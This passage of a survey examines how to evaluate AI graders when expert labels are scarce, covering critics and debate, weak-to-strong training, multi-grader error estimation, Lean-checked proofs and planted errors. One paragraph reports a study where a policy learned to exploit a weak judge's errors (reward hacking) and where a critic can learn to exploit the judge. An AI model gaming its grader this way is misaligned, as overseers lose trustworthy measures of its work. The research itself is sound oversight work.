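A simpler aid is a written critique that points out an answer's faults. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented problems. Their own experiments used programming problems and grid puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model acting as judge passed or rejected the answer. The baseline was open consultancy.

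| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in judge's macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

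In the three successful pairs, the critic cut the judge's false-pass rate by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed its false rejections. False passes are the errors to reduce first in training. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provides most of the benefit with less computation.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A team also needs labeled answers to find out whether its critic is better than its judge, so on tasks without labels it has to assume that an advantage measured elsewhere still holds.

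A debate can also mislead a weak judge. In Carro and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the small Gemma 3 4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a critic during training. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned mathematics with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. With a critic, the judge remained accurate throughout training and the policy reached a higher peak accuracy. The critic also needs constraints, because it can learn to win by exploiting the judge. The researchers could measure these effects only because the problems had known answers.

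### From easy tasks to hard ones

Another approach relies on labels for easier tasks. In an *easy-to-hard* test, researchers train or check a grader on tasks that people can label, then score it on harder ones whose answers they know but withhold. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained an evaluator on easy problems and used it to select or reward a model's answers to hard ones. The approach assumes the labels on the easy problems are good and that the same skill is enough for the hard ones.

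Later studies of problem-solving models show that the second assumption can be fragile. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that most methods of training on short procedures, such as three-step plans, also improved performance on longer ones, though performance fell as the problems grew more complex. When the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the gain was almost zero or negative. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which defined difficulty by models' results, found only limited transfer between easy and hard tasks in either direction.

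Both studies are about solving problems, so they are indirect evidence about grading. The direct evidence described earlier is discouraging, though, because graders missed a much larger share of the mistakes in stronger models' answers.

*Weak-to-strong* training, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, keeps the hard tasks but accepts worse labels. A weak model, standing in for fallible people, labels the tasks, and a strong model trains on those labels. Researchers compare the result with the same strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 70% of the time after training on the weak model's labels and 80% after training on correct ones. The method has then recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%.

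The strong model can do better than its teacher if it already has the relevant knowledge and the teacher's errors are hard to learn. If the teacher always passes fluent but wrong answers, the strong model may learn to pass them too. Its agreement with the teacher's labels would then be misleadingly high, as it is for a grader that copies experts' mistakes.

### Estimating error rates without expert labels

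If no single source of labels is reliable, a team can try to infer each grader's error rates from how several graders agree. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, build on the same idea as Dawid-Skene estimation. At least three graders mark each answer, and their errors must be independent once the true label is known. The share of answers that all three pass is then

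*θs*₁*s*₂*s*₃ + (1 − *θ*)*f*₁*f*₂*f*₃,

where *θ* is the share of right answers, *s* is a grader's sensitivity and *f* is its false-pass rate. Similar equations hold for the other combinations of verdicts. Three graders can produce eight combinations, which give seven independent proportions, and there are seven unknowns. The equations can therefore be solved, provided that the graders do better than chance.

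If the graders share an error, this can fail without any sign that it has. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, 40% are plainly wrong, and 10% are wrong but fluent. Each of three graders independently passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the plainly wrong ones, but all three pass every fluent wrong answer.

| | True value | Estimate from the three graders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers | 50% | 60% |
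| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The method counts nearly all the fluent wrong answers as right. Its estimates reproduce every observed proportion exactly, so a team cannot detect the mistake from the verdicts. Adding a fourth grader to the three provides six checks, but if the new grader had the same fault, the discrepancy would be so small that the team would need more than 10,000 answers to detect it reliably. But 22% of the answers that all three graders passed are wrong, so someone able to judge 20 of them would almost certainly find a wrong one.

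Egami and Shin relax the condition by requiring graders' errors to be independent only among answers with similar observed features, such as length, difficulty or a numerical summary of the text. If graders make the same errors because some texts are long, accounting for length can remove the problem. They also recommend using graders from different model families. They allow errors to be related within a family, as long as at least three groups are independent.

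Egami and Shin tested the method on 1,412 online complaints in China, estimating how an accusation of local wrongdoing was related to whether officials reported the complaint upward. With labels from three language models and none from experts, the 95% intervals contained the benchmark based on all the expert labels 86.2% of the time. Using any one model's labels without correction lowered this to between 15% and 57%. A method that used 500 expert labels reached 98.1%. The 86.2% is respectable but short of the intended 95%, and they recommend collecting some expert labels when independence is in serious doubt.

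Model graders often make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among accurate frontier models, even those from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

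*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 12 HealthBench cases where one grader confidently contradicted the physicians. Three other graders judged the same cases, and 32 of their 36 verdicts matched the first grader's, compared with 10 expected by chance. The graders may share a fault, or some of the physicians' labels may be wrong, and comparing more graders can't settle which.

### Proofs that a computer can check

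Mathematics offers labels that depend much less on human judgment. When a proof is written in Lean, a computer can check every step, even if no available expert could follow the argument. OpenAI's October 2026 release of manuscripts shows how much these checks cover. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three a day after the release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

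About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, points out. The release came with a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of some of the results. The withdrawals therefore don't count against Lean, but they show that a Lean proof for one paper is no evidence that another paper in the release is correct.

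Even when a paper has Lean code, the code may prove something other than the paper's main result. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper addresses Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said otherwise. Labeling the whole paper "checked" would credit the code with a result it doesn't contain.

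A formal statement can also differ from the intended one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that statement would pass the check, but a proof of a statement that is accidentally too easy could. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) therefore advises mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if a model writes the proofs.

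With machine checking, experts have to judge only the meaning of a statement, not the whole proof. Reading the statement is usually much easier than checking the proof, but it can still be a lot of work. For a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines. In Epoch AI's set of 68 open problems, AI wrote 18 of the formal statements, and Epoch warns that they may contain errors.

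These manuscripts would make an unbalanced trusted set for a grader of prose proofs. The checked theorems could supply many right answers, although the written proof of a correct theorem can still be flawed. The only known wrong answers are three manuscripts that share one underlying error. A grader that passed everything would have perfect sensitivity, and the team would have almost no evidence about its specificity. Counting the papers without Lean code as wrong would be a mistake, since nobody has shown that most of them contain errors.

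### Planted errors and later outcomes

A team can create the missing wrong answers by planting errors in sound ones. *Tampered ML* (2026) does this with proposals for machine-learning experiments. A model gets two versions of a proposal that differ by one planted flaw and has to pick the sound one. Frontier models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended on which version came first. They also tended to pick designs with specific, conventional-looking features, even when those features contained the flaw.

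When a pair consists of an original and a copy with a planted error, the label comes from how the pair was made, so no expert has to find the flaw. Someone still has to check that the original is sound and that the change damages it. A changed sign in a proof, for example, could be a harmless misprint. Comparing two versions is also easier than reviewing a single proposal with several subtle problems. Failure on planted errors is therefore good evidence against a grader, but success is weaker evidence for it, especially if a model's natural mistakes look different from the planted ones.

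Later events can provide labels too. A biopsy may confirm a diagnosis, and an experiment may produce the result that a model predicted. In the shopping-search trial described earlier, a test with real customers confirmed which system was best. These labels can reveal errors that graders and experts share, but they arrive late and often only for answers that someone acted on. If doctors order biopsies mainly when they already suspect cancer, the confirmed cases won't represent the rest. Luck also affects outcomes, so good advice can be followed by a bad result.

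### When labelable tasks support trust in the rest

Suppose experts can label 70% of a model's answers and find that 80% of those are right. If we assume nothing about the other 30%, the overall share of right answers could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. More labels on the first group won't narrow that range. A grader can narrow it only if its error rates on the answers experts can label are some guide to its error rates on the rest.

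Simple random sampling can't justify that step, because difficulty affects both which answers get labels and how the grader performs. The case for it is stronger when experts skipped answers for an unrelated reason, such as running short of time one day. It is also fairly strong when the harder task consists of more steps of the same kind and the grader checks each one separately. It is weak when the harder task requires a new skill, or when a much stronger model wrote the answers.

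A team can test the inference on tasks that experts can label. It could sort answers by how long experts need to check them, predict the grader's errors on the slowest group from its errors on the faster ones, and compare the prediction with the experts' labels. Suppose specificity is 0.85 for answers that take five minutes to check, 0.75 for those that take an hour and 0.65 for those that take a day. If the grader passes 60% of still harder answers and its sensitivity is 0.9, the average specificity of 0.75, which ignores the trend, implies that 54% are right, while continuing the trend to 0.55 implies 33%. Some of the decline may come from experts making more mistakes on difficult answers, so the slowest group needs especially careful labels.

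Even a successful prediction justifies extrapolating only slightly beyond the tested range. Training can make that extrapolation fail, because a policy may find errors that exist only on tasks nobody checks. The best safeguard is to pay a few outside specialists to label a random sample of the hardest answers that the grader passed, even if each label takes days. If all 20 answers in such a sample are right, up to about 14% of the rest could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. That error rate may be acceptable for ranking models but not for relying on a single proof or treatment plan.
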